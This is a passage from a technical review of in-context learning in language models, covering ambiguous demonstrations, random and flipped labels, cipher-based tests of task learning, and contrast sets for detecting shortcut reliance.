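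When the instruction named the feature, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks. The instruction-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, but all the other models, including Davinci and smaller instruction-trained models, did relatively poorly. Only models that were both large and trained on human feedback used a one-sentence instruction reliably.

In the other main experiment, the instruction didn't name the feature, so the model had to infer it from up to 20 labelled examples. The two features varied independently, so each example after the first had an even chance of ruling out the wrong one. After ten examples, the chance that both still fitted was 1 in 512. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples rule out one feature and is always right afterwards. Every model did much worse than this learner. The best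 model, text-davinci-002, did better than the 96 human participants, though some participants may have been tired or distracted by the end.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci on just 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and surpassed it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance. How well a model handles ambiguous prompts therefore depends on whether its training contained such prompts, and a poor score does not necessarily reflect a lasting limit.

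### A rule or a resemblance?

H-accuracy treats a model as if it applied one of two rules, but the model might apply neither and instead give a query the label of the demonstrations that the query most resembles. A negative film review shares much of its vocabulary with positive film reviews, so a model that relies on overall similarity could appear to use topic as its rule.

The partial-exposure test separates rule-based from similarity-based generalization. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran it on language models with prompts built from three statements. Two gave the made-up label "hib" to a red triangle and a red square, and the third gave the label "fep" to a blue square. The query is a blue triangle. Colour alone accounts for all three labels, so a model that looks for the simplest rule answers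 "fep". A model that goes by similarity has no basis for choosing, because the blue triangle shares its shape with a "hib" and its colour with a "fep", and the red square shares nothing with it. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), which introduced the test, reports that people typically follow the rule. Colour is the simplest rule that fits, but "blue squares are fep and everything else is hib" also accounts for the three statements, and it makes the blue triangle a "hib".

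A model might answer "fep" merely because it favours colour over shape. To check for this, Chan and colleagues ran a control without the red square, so that colour and shape were equally predictive. They then measured how much more often the model went by colour when the red square was included. They ran the same comparison for shape, with the red square labelled "fep". A language model with 70 billion parameters preferred colour in the control, but in both versions of the test it relied more on the predictive feature than it had in the control, so it was partly rule-based. The effect was smaller at 7 billion parameters and practically absent at 1 billion.

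Chan and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data. These models followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in training, but relied on similarity to the examples when those were in the prompt. Further training on sequences that required a rule made them follow rules when the examples were in the prompt too. A small model's "preference for the cue" in a shortcut benchmark may therefore only be a tendency to match similar texts, and a test with two competing rules cannot distinguish the two.

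### Is following the cue an error?

When every demonstration fits both rules, a model that chooses the one the researchers did not intend is not clearly wrong. Tamkin and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a form of task ambiguity, and the people in their study had defaults too. On sentences with a negation, the participants scored 100% without being told that negation was the intended feature. If they assumed that negation mattered, the same assumption would have lowered their scores whenever the intended feature was the proper noun.

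Models may also respond to reasonable hints in the wording. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, showed versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o a green cube with one made-up name and a yellow sphere with another, then asked about a yellow cube. Across this and two similar tests, the models moderately preferred shape to colour. When the objects were described in text, the preference shifted towards whichever feature came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be treating word order as a sign of which feature matters, as people sometimes do.

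Probability theory makes the objection more precise. Suppose that, before reading any examples, a learner considers sentiment nine times as likely as punctuation to be the intended rule. Suppose also that it expects 10% of labels to be wrong. After each demonstration, it multiplies its odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules gave to the observed label:

new odds = old odds × p(label | sentiment rule) / p(label | punctuation rule)

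Both rules give the label of an ambiguous demonstration a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many such demonstrations the prompt contains. The learner will answer by sentiment every time, and nothing in the prompt is evidence against the sentiment rule.

If the prompt also includes a positive review that ends in a period, with the label that the punctuation rule predicts, that label must be an error under the sentiment rule. It therefore has a probability of 0.1 under the sentiment rule and 0.9 under the punctuation rule, a ratio of 1 to 9.

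| Demonstrations so far | Odds, sentiment to punctuation |
|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 |
| Any number of ambiguous ones | 9 to 1 |
| One disambiguating demonstration added | 1 to 1 |
| A second one added | 1 to 9 |

Models can score similarly on ambiguous prompts even when the strengths of their preferences differ greatly, because a learner that always gives the more probable answer will follow sentiment on every query whether its odds are 51 to 49 or a million to one. H-accuracy on ambiguous prompts shows the direction of a preference and how consistently the model acts on it. To measure its strength, researchers have to add contrary evidence and see how much the model needs before it switches. The same reasoning predicts the result in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that the advantage of demonstrations that identify a rule generally grows with their number, since each one shifts the odds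 and ambiguous ones do not.

Real models are not exactly Bayesian, but the comparison has some support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account of large language models. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) that models shown flips of biased coins broadly followed Bayesian updating, and that most deviations came from poor starting assumptions.

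### When a preference becomes a fault

A test with only ambiguous demonstrations measures a model's prior preference between rules. That preference may be inconvenient, but it is a fault only if the model keeps following it after instructions or evidence settle the task. By this standard, text-davinci-002 handled topic acceptably, because it defaulted to sentiment but dropped that default when instructions or evidence pointed to topic.

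Its behaviour on punctuation is much harder to defend. It still followed sentiment on 85.4% of queries when instructed to label reviews by their final punctuation mark, and on 98.0% when given eight disambiguating demonstrations. With 10% label noise, eight such demonstrations shift the odds towards punctuation by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million, so a learner would still favour sentiment only if it started with even higher odds for sentiment. The behaviour is easier to defend if the learner expects 40% noise, because the factor is then only about 26, but such a learner could hardly learn anything from 16 demonstrations.

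The model may have been unable to detect the punctuation. Even with explanations that pointed to it, accuracy on punctuation was 49.5%, no better than chance. Such an inability would explain why the model failed to find the right rule, but not why it was confident in the wrong one, because sentiment gave the wrong label for eight of the 16 demonstrations and so did not predict the labels. Inability better explains the failures on length, where the instruction asked whether a review had more than 40 words. A prompt in which punctuation varies and sentiment does not would be a useful test of whether the model can apply the punctuation rule at all.

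A single demonstration can overturn a model's almost total preference for one rule, at least if the model has learned to rely on the demonstrations' labels. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, wrote prompts in which all but one of the demonstrations fitted two rules. In one task, the model had to pick a letter from a short string, either by its position or because it differed from the rest. Without the disambiguating demonstration, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, got 98.0% right when the correct rule was position and 0.5% when it was to pick the odd letter. With that demonstration included, it got 99.0% right overall. Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on such prompts, so this is not typical behaviour. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemma-2 2B on putting verbs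 in the past tense. The model was still 95% accurate when seven of ten demonstrations used verbs whose form doesn't change and so fitted plain copying equally well.

It is easy to misjudge whether a prompt's examples fit only one rule. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that pairs Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asks about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer is its producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". They attribute the error to ambiguity, since North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country. But only the producer rule fits both pairs, because Apple is not a country, so the answer counts as a mild fault.

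A model's preference between two rules can also matter when neither choice is an error. Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. Both demonstrations used Japanese names and a data centre in Japan, so the model could either keep the Japanese location for a new person or match the location to the name. It switched locations far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Either reading fits the demonstrations, but few companies would want the location of someone's data to depend on the apparent origin of their name. Adding one example with a name from a given group made the model almost perfect on other names from that group.

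When the demonstrations in a prompt fit two rules, the best response may be to ask what the user wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that models can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking. A model gets no credit for asking on a benchmark that accepts only 0 or 1 as an answer.

### What this means for planted cues

The prompts in which Tang and colleagues planted a sentence are also ambiguous. They fit a rule based on sentiment, a rule based on the planted sentence, and a mixed rule that answers "positive" if the sentence is present and otherwise goes by sentiment. OPT-13B's behavior was closest to the mixed rule, because it still labelled most reviews without the sentence correctly. None of the demonstrations contradicts the mixed rule, even when only one contains the sentence. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model gave weight to an irrelevant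 sentence, but not that it disregarded evidence.

The more clearly the rest of the prompt identifies the task, the stronger the case for calling it an error to follow the cue. Labels such as "positive" and "negative" point to sentiment, and the task in a multiple-choice question is to choose the right answer, whether or not there is a black square beside one option. Researchers could remove most of the doubt by adding an instruction that names the intended rule, or a few negative demonstrations that contain the planted sentence. If the model still answered "positive" whenever the sentence appeared, and could do the task without it, calling this an error would no longer depend on what the researchers had in mind.

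## Demonstrations with random, flipped or recoded labels

A model can acquire a shortcut from its prompt only if the labels in the demonstrations affect its answers. Researchers usually test this by keeping the inputs and changing the labels. A model that does what Pan and colleagues call task learning should then give different answers, while one that does only task recognition should ignore how inputs and labels are paired. With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the expected accuracy is as follows.

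| Labels in the demonstrations | Task recognition only | Task learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | Near 50% |
| Flipped, so that every positive review has the label "negative" and the reverse | High | Near 0% |
| Unrelated symbols, one for each class | Near 50% | High |

Accuracy here means agreement with the true label or the symbol that stands for it. Real models fall between the two columns, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about where.

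### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the dispute with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the same label set. They used each model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label for the query, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the query text most probable.

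Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice, although it lost nearly 10 points in classification. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source did more harm, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, as did replacing the labels with random English words, which lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to use. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing how inputs and labels correspond.

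Random labels are a weaker test of this than they seem, because they remove the evidence for the usual rule without supporting the opposite one. Consider again a learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong. In a two-label task, about eight of 16 random labels will be correct. Those eight multiply the learner's odds for the sentiment rule over the reversed rule by 9⁸, and the eight wrong ones divide them by 9⁸. The odds end where they started, so the learner still answers by sentiment, even though it has taken every label into account.

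However, a learner that considers random labels at all possible should become much less sure of its answers. The probability of these 16 labels is (1/2)¹⁶ if they are random, about 3,500 times the probability if they follow sentiment with 10% errors, which is 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸. Accuracy would not show this drop in confidence as long as the learner still considered the right label even slightly more probable.

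### Evidence that correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that Min and colleagues' averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. They varied the share of correct labels from 0 to 100% and fitted a straight line to the results:

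accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × share of correct labels

The slope b₁, which they call sensitivity, was 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in their own set-up, meaning that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. On single datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. It tended to be low where the model could hardly do the task even with correct labels. This weakens the earlier result, because a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues noted that several of their models, used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets.

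Yoo and colleagues also proposed a ratio that compares the effect of correct labels with the whole benefit of the demonstrations:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If these accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60%, the ratio is 10/20, so half the benefit depends on the labels being correct. The ratio becomes unstable when demonstrations barely help, because the denominator is then close to zero.

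The 80-point drop on hate speech also calls for caution, because unbalanced labels alone could produce it. If nine posts in ten are harmless, flipping every label turns a prompt that mostly contains "harmless" into one that mostly contains "hateful". A model that repeats the most frequent label would then fall from 90% to 10% accuracy without using the pairing of posts and labels. Yoo and colleagues suspected such an effect and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

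Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the context window. Their main measure was the log probability the model gave the correct label. For LLaMA-2 70B on film reviews, randomizing the demonstration labels lowered this by 0.51 on average. With natural logarithms, a fall in probability from 90% to 54% would be a decrease of that size. The decrease was 0.80 for news topics but only 0.04 for one paraphrase dataset. When correct labels allowed a model to do better than guessing, random labels almost always made it worse.

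These results fit the learner described above, whose confidence falls before its accuracy does. Kossen and colleagues add that the effect of random labels grows with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model, while Min and colleagues used only 16 demonstrations in most tests and only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

They also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data: identifying which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat chance. A model may have learned in training what authorship identification is, but it could learn how these two people write only from the prompt. The results are therefore strong evidence for some task learning, although a model could beat chance by using a single habit, such as one author's punctuation.

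### Flipped labels and model size

Flipping every label makes it easier to tell whether a model follows the demonstrations or its training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the prompt.

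Text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. The GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance, and small models in other families changed little. PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, went as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger and that instruction training weakens it. But text-davinci-002, which followed the flipped labels most closely, was also instruction-trained, which complicates the second conclusion.

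Kossen and colleagues later disputed the sharp line between small and large models. They scored answers against the flipped labels and found accuracy significantly above chance, so models could learn these labels to some extent. But the models stayed much less certain than with the usual labels, and their certainty levelled off well before the prompt was full. On news topics, the entropy of LLaMA-2 70B's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.00 higher with flipped labels; the maximum for four classes is 1.39. They take this as a sign that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from training. Telling the model about the flip helped at first but made no difference once the prompt had enough demonstrations.

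*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers (2025)* reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned flipped labels. These included models that replace attention, the usual way language models combine information from different words, with other mechanisms. Attention-based models still gained the most from extra demonstrations.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues the opposite, that small models cannot flip their labels. When given demonstrations with reversed labels, the models matched the flipped label on 51.6% of IMDB film reviews and 52.6% of SST-2 reviews. Both figures are close to chance, so the models had at least stopped applying the usual rule reliably. The paper puts more weight on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. In a two-label task the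 two always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that had learned the flip perfectly.

### Unrelated words and symbols as labels

Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict the usual meaning of words such as "positive". Labels like "foo" and "bar" remove that meaning, so a model can choose correctly between them only by using the input-label pairs in the prompt. When Wei and colleagues switched to such labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance at 540 billion. Instruction training helped with these labels, and Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points. Each dataset had only 100 queries, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

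Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and symbols in place of the labels to measure task learning. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of various sizes on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed largely flat as models grew or prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large ones kept improving with more. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words.

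The prompts with symbols also lacked the wording that named the task, such as "The sentiment is", which may account for some of the small models' difficulty. But the overall pattern agrees with Wei and colleagues' results. It also helps explain why Min and colleagues found only small drops, since most of the models they tested were of sizes at which performance comes mainly from recognizing the task.

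Other studies support treating the two processes as distinct. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the processes compete during training, and that more competition goes with worse in-context learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced the processes to different attention heads, small components that pass information between words.

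A symbol test does not rule out recognition, however. A model might recognise from the texts alone that the task is sentiment, sort the reviews as it learned to do in training, and use the prompt only to work out which of the two labels, "foo" or "bar", means positive. Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they measure could count as an advanced form of recognition. The authorship test is less open to this objection, because the models could not have learned those two writing styles in training.

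The set of labels in the prompt can also matter more than their pairing with the inputs. When Liu (2026) gave every demonstration the same label in *In-Context Fixation*, accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the demonstrations used several nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. These results are compatible with Min and colleagues' results, because random labels still show the model every possible answer.

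### The "demonstration shortcut"

Recognition can also go wrong when all the labels are correct. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "demonstration shortcut" for reliance on the model's existing associations with the demonstration texts rather than on the relation between those texts and their labels.

They gave GPT-J four prompts for sorting news into world, sports, business and technology. The prompts had the same labels in the same order, with every label equally frequent, but each prompt's articles leaned towards a single topic. In the prompt that leaned towards business, for instance, a technology example was about sales documents at the software company Oracle. The table gives the average probability of each answer over 100 test articles, 25 from each class.

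| Answer | Prompt that leaned towards this topic | The other three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Sports | 0.30 | 0.25 in each |
| Technology | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| World | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.22 |

Each answer was most probable with the prompt that leaned towards its topic. The shifts were modest, and the test used only one prompt for each topic, but neither the order nor the frequency of the labels can explain the shifts. Song and colleagues list this reliance on prior meaning under domain-label bias, one of the "instinctive" shortcuts, which they define as independent of the demonstrations. The association between an article's words and a topic comes from training, but the demonstrations determine which answer becomes more probable.

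Jang and colleagues correct for the effect by estimating how much the demonstrations favour each label. They hide each demonstration's label and ask the model to predict the label from the other demonstrations, once with the text intact and once with its words shuffled. They then divide the model's probability for each answer to the real query by the average of these predictions. Suppose the model gives an article a probability of 0.34 for business and 0.28 for technology, while the predictions for the demonstrations average 0.40 and 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.85 and 1.40, so the answer changes from business to technology.

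Over 27 datasets, the correction raised GPT-J's average macro F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 with the usual labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with arbitrary numbers. The gain with numbers is hard to attribute to the labels' meaning, since "7" has no obvious link to sport or business. The correction probably also removes other biases, such as a preference for the most recent label, so the gain does not measure the demonstration shortcut alone.

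### ICL Ciphers

In all the tests with changed labels, the model can still recognise the task from the inputs. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the labels and replaced some of the words in the demonstrations and the query with unrelated words. Under a reversible code, each word always has the same replacement and no two words share one, so the original text can in principle be recovered. Under an irreversible code, every occurrence gets a new random replacement. Both codes replace the same words, and Fang and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy between them to learning.

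In a small example with four words, the reversible version of the code turns "great" into "spoon", "spoon" into "dull", "dull" into "cloud" and "cloud" into "great".

| Original | Reversible code | Irreversible code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a great cast | a spoon cast | a cloud cast | positive |
| a dull script | a cloud script | a spoon script | negative |
| a great score | a spoon score | a dull score | positive |
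| a dull plot | a cloud plot | a great plot | negative |
| a great ending | a spoon ending | a spoon ending | ? |

With the reversible code, "spoon" appears with "positive" twice and "cloud" with "negative" twice, so the demonstrations support "positive" for the query. With the irreversible code, "spoon" appears only once in the demonstrations, by chance in a negative text, and gives no information about the original word. If a model gets 70% of such queries right with the reversible code and 60% with the irreversible one, the measure of learning is the 10-point difference.

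The real codes cover between 10% and 60% of a model's vocabulary. They swap tokens (words or parts of words) only with others of similar frequency, and they leave punctuation unchanged. Fang and colleagues also choose demonstrations that contain the query's disguised words, so that the model has a chance to learn them. The tasks are sentiment (SST-2 and Amazon reviews), choosing the best of four continuations (HellaSwag) and choosing which of two options fills a gap in a sentence (WinoGrande). The next table gives accuracy in percent with 20 demonstrations, first with the irreversible code and then with the reversible one.

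| Task and share of vocabulary in the code | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

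The reversible code gave higher accuracy than the irreversible code in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Most gains were below 6 points, and the largest was Qwen's 9.5 points on HellaSwag. Many scores with the irreversible code were well above chance because the model could still use the undisguised words, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, the gain grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. An instruction-trained version of the model and the larger Llama 3.1 70B had similar gains. The 70B result is surprising if task learning improves with model size, as Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues argue that the consistency of the gain matters more than its size, because the disguised tasks are very hard. They did not test reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

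A model that relies on single words would earn a good score for learning on the sentiment tasks, which is a serious weakness in the test for research on shortcuts. In the small example, the model only needs to notice that "spoon" goes with "positive", without working out that "spoon" stands for "great". OPT-13B made the same kind of association with "This is a shortcut." in Tang and colleagues' prompts.

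That explanation works less well for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the answer is an option number. Another possible explanation is that the reversible code preserves repetition within a query, while the irreversible code does not. If "piano" occurs in both the question and the right option, the reversible code replaces it with the same string in both places. A model that favours options that share words with the question could therefore do better with the reversible code without learning anything from the demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B's results on HellaSwag are compatible with this, since its gain fell from 2.5 points with five demonstrations to 0.8 with 50. Running both codes with no demonstrations would show how much of the difference comes from the query alone.

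Fang and colleagues also looked at Llama's intermediate layers. As a reversible replacement word recurred in the prompt, the model came to rank it above the original word where the original would have stood. The model could have been decoding the text, or it could have had a general tendency to predict repeated words, since by then the replacement had appeared in the prompt many times and the original had not.

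### Why a model follows or ignores the labels

The flipped-label test measures how much weight a model gives to the prompt relative to its knowledge from training, but not how much weight it should give. Suppose a clinic labels reports of bad news "positive" because the patients' test results were positive. A model should follow those labels even though they clash with the usual sentiment. But if someone has accidentally swapped two columns in a spreadsheet of reviews, the model would do better to ignore the labels. The two prompts could look much alike. Wei and colleagues treat following flipped labels as an ability, whereas Li and colleagues' benchmark of pseudoscientific rules counts following the demonstrations as an error.

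A model can reasonably discount a few odd labels, but 32 flipped labels out of 32 are very unlikely to be separate errors. A model that still follows the labels' usual meaning must either be treating them as one systematic mistake or be unable to apply the reversed rule. Testing the same model with symbols as labels helps to distinguish these explanations. If it learns "foo" and "bar" easily but does poorly with flipped labels, as Flan-PaLM did, it evidently can use the pairing of inputs and labels but is hindered by the words' usual meaning.

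A model that follows flipped labels may have learned the reversed rule, or it may just be copying the label of whichever demonstration resembles the query. Kossen and colleagues found a related habit when they switched from usual to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round. The models leaned towards the labelling used in the second half, nearer the query. Copying is a less likely explanation for high scores with symbols as labels on tasks where similar texts often have different answers. One such task is judging whether one sentence follows from another, on which OpenAI's largest Codex model scored above 80% with "foo" and "bar" as labels.

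Evidence that a model has learned from its demonstrations doesn't show which feature of the input it has learned to use. If positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, flipping the labels reverses both the sentiment rule and the topic rule. A model that sorts by topic will reverse its answers just as one that sorts by sentiment does, and both will get full marks for task learning. The ability to follow flipped labels also doesn't guarantee that a model can switch to a different feature. Text-davinci-002 reversed most of its answers when Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, but in Si and colleagues' experiment it kept sorting by sentiment after eight demonstrations had pointed to punctuation. The experiments used different tasks and numbers of demonstrations, but they also required the model to learn different things. A flip only renames the classes, while a change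 from sentiment to punctuation requires the model to use a different feature of the text.

Greater sensitivity to labels may even make acquired shortcuts more likely. Song and colleagues suggest this is one reason larger models sometimes rely on them more, since a model that is better at learning new pairings from a prompt will also learn misleading ones better. To find out which feature a model has learned, researchers have to change the inputs so that the features predict different labels. One way is to use counterfactual demonstrations, in which a small edit to the text changes its correct label.

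## Small edits that change the right answer: contrast sets and counterfactual demonstrations

One negative review in the IMDb film dataset contains the sentence "I was extremely tolerant, and sat through the entire film" and ends with "I felt quite sick by the end". Changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" makes the review positive. Nearly everything else stays the same, including the topic, the length, the punctuation and a remark that the film "got a bad review in the paper". A model that relies on any of these unchanged features will give both versions the same label, so it will get one of them wrong.

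This pair comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Researchers don't have to choose a cue in advance to use a contrast set, as they do in tests with planted cues or ambiguous demonstrations. Any cue that the edit leaves unchanged points to the same label for both versions, so one of them is a disambiguating query for that cue.

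### Contrast sets and consistency

The formal definition starts from a test item x and a distance d between texts. Around x lie all the texts within a small distance ε, each with its correct label:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample of slightly edited versions of an input, usually chosen so that their correct label differs from the original's. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for measuring the size of an edit and leave experts to judge what counts as small. Contrast consistency is the share of sets on which a model gets every item right. In their results, they count the original item as part of the set.

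The contrast sets cover ten datasets, and most were built with help from the people who had created the original dataset. The editors did not look at a model's answers while they worked, because that would have tailored the edits to that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, but the film reviews took about seven minutes each (about 70 hours for 588 reviews).

The models were at or near the best of their time, and each had been fine-tuned on the original dataset. The table shows results for six of the ten datasets, in percent. Scores for Quoref and DROP are F1, which measures overlap with the right answer.

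| Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| For or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Tracking who is who in a passage (Quoref) | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Counting and arithmetic on a passage (DROP) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
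| Attaching a phrase to the right word | Parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

To check whether the edited items were harder, the researchers tested themselves on items that someone else had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so part of XLNet's 15-point drop is probably due to harder questions.

### The arithmetic of consistency

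A model can have low consistency without using a shortcut. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four items of a set right only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. By contrast, a model that always follows a cue that the edit doesn't change gets exactly one item right in each pair whose correct answer flips, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

The next table works this out for pairs with different labels.

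| Model | Accuracy | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 10% of items | 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Follows the cue on 20% of pairs, otherwise right | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Always follows the cue | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The two models with 90% accuracy are almost impossible to tell apart, although one uses a shortcut on a fifth of the pairs. BERT's reported consistency of 77.8% on film reviews likewise adds almost no information beyond its two accuracies. Independent errors at those accuracies would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842 = 79.0%, and the lowest value they allow is about 78%.

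The parser's result is more informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If each sentence counts once, the parser got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs, exactly one right in 76.1%, and both wrong in 6.6%. If its errors on the two versions had been independent, it would have gotten exactly one right in only 51% of pairs. The parser seems to have had a fixed preference for each combination of words. Gardner and colleagues explain the result the same way.

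Even zero consistency doesn't prove that a model follows a cue, because a model that always answers "positive" also gets one item of each pair right. Researchers can rule this out by checking whether the model's answers vary from pair to pair.

Consistency can also be higher than independent errors would predict. The BoolQ sets averaged almost five edits each. If all the sets were the same size, independent errors would give RoBERTa a consistency of about 17%, but its actual consistency was 59%. Its errors were probably concentrated in a minority of difficult passages. Raw consistency depends so much on set size that comparing it across datasets makes little sense.

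### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by crowd workers

The film reviews in these contrast sets came from an earlier project, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit the reviews, asking two workers to rewrite each of 2,500 reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. After inspection, 2,440 reviews had a usable rewrite. Some workers swapped adjectives or star ratings, while others added sarcasm or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

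Workers also edited 2,500 pairs from the natural language inference dataset SNLI. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis that may follow from it, and is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The workers changed one sentence at a time to produce each of the other two labels. A different group of workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. The same kind of network trained on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on originals. The first result suggests that the original reviews contained misleading cues. But if only the originals had contained them, training on the edited reviews should have worked for both sets, so the edited reviews evidently had regularities of their own.

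Training on both kinds together gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edits. Part of such a gain may come from having more data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited pairs improved generalization no more than a similar number of ordinary pairs, and that they could make models less robust on challenge examples. It still recommends expert edits for testing.

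### Contrast sets as queries in a prompt

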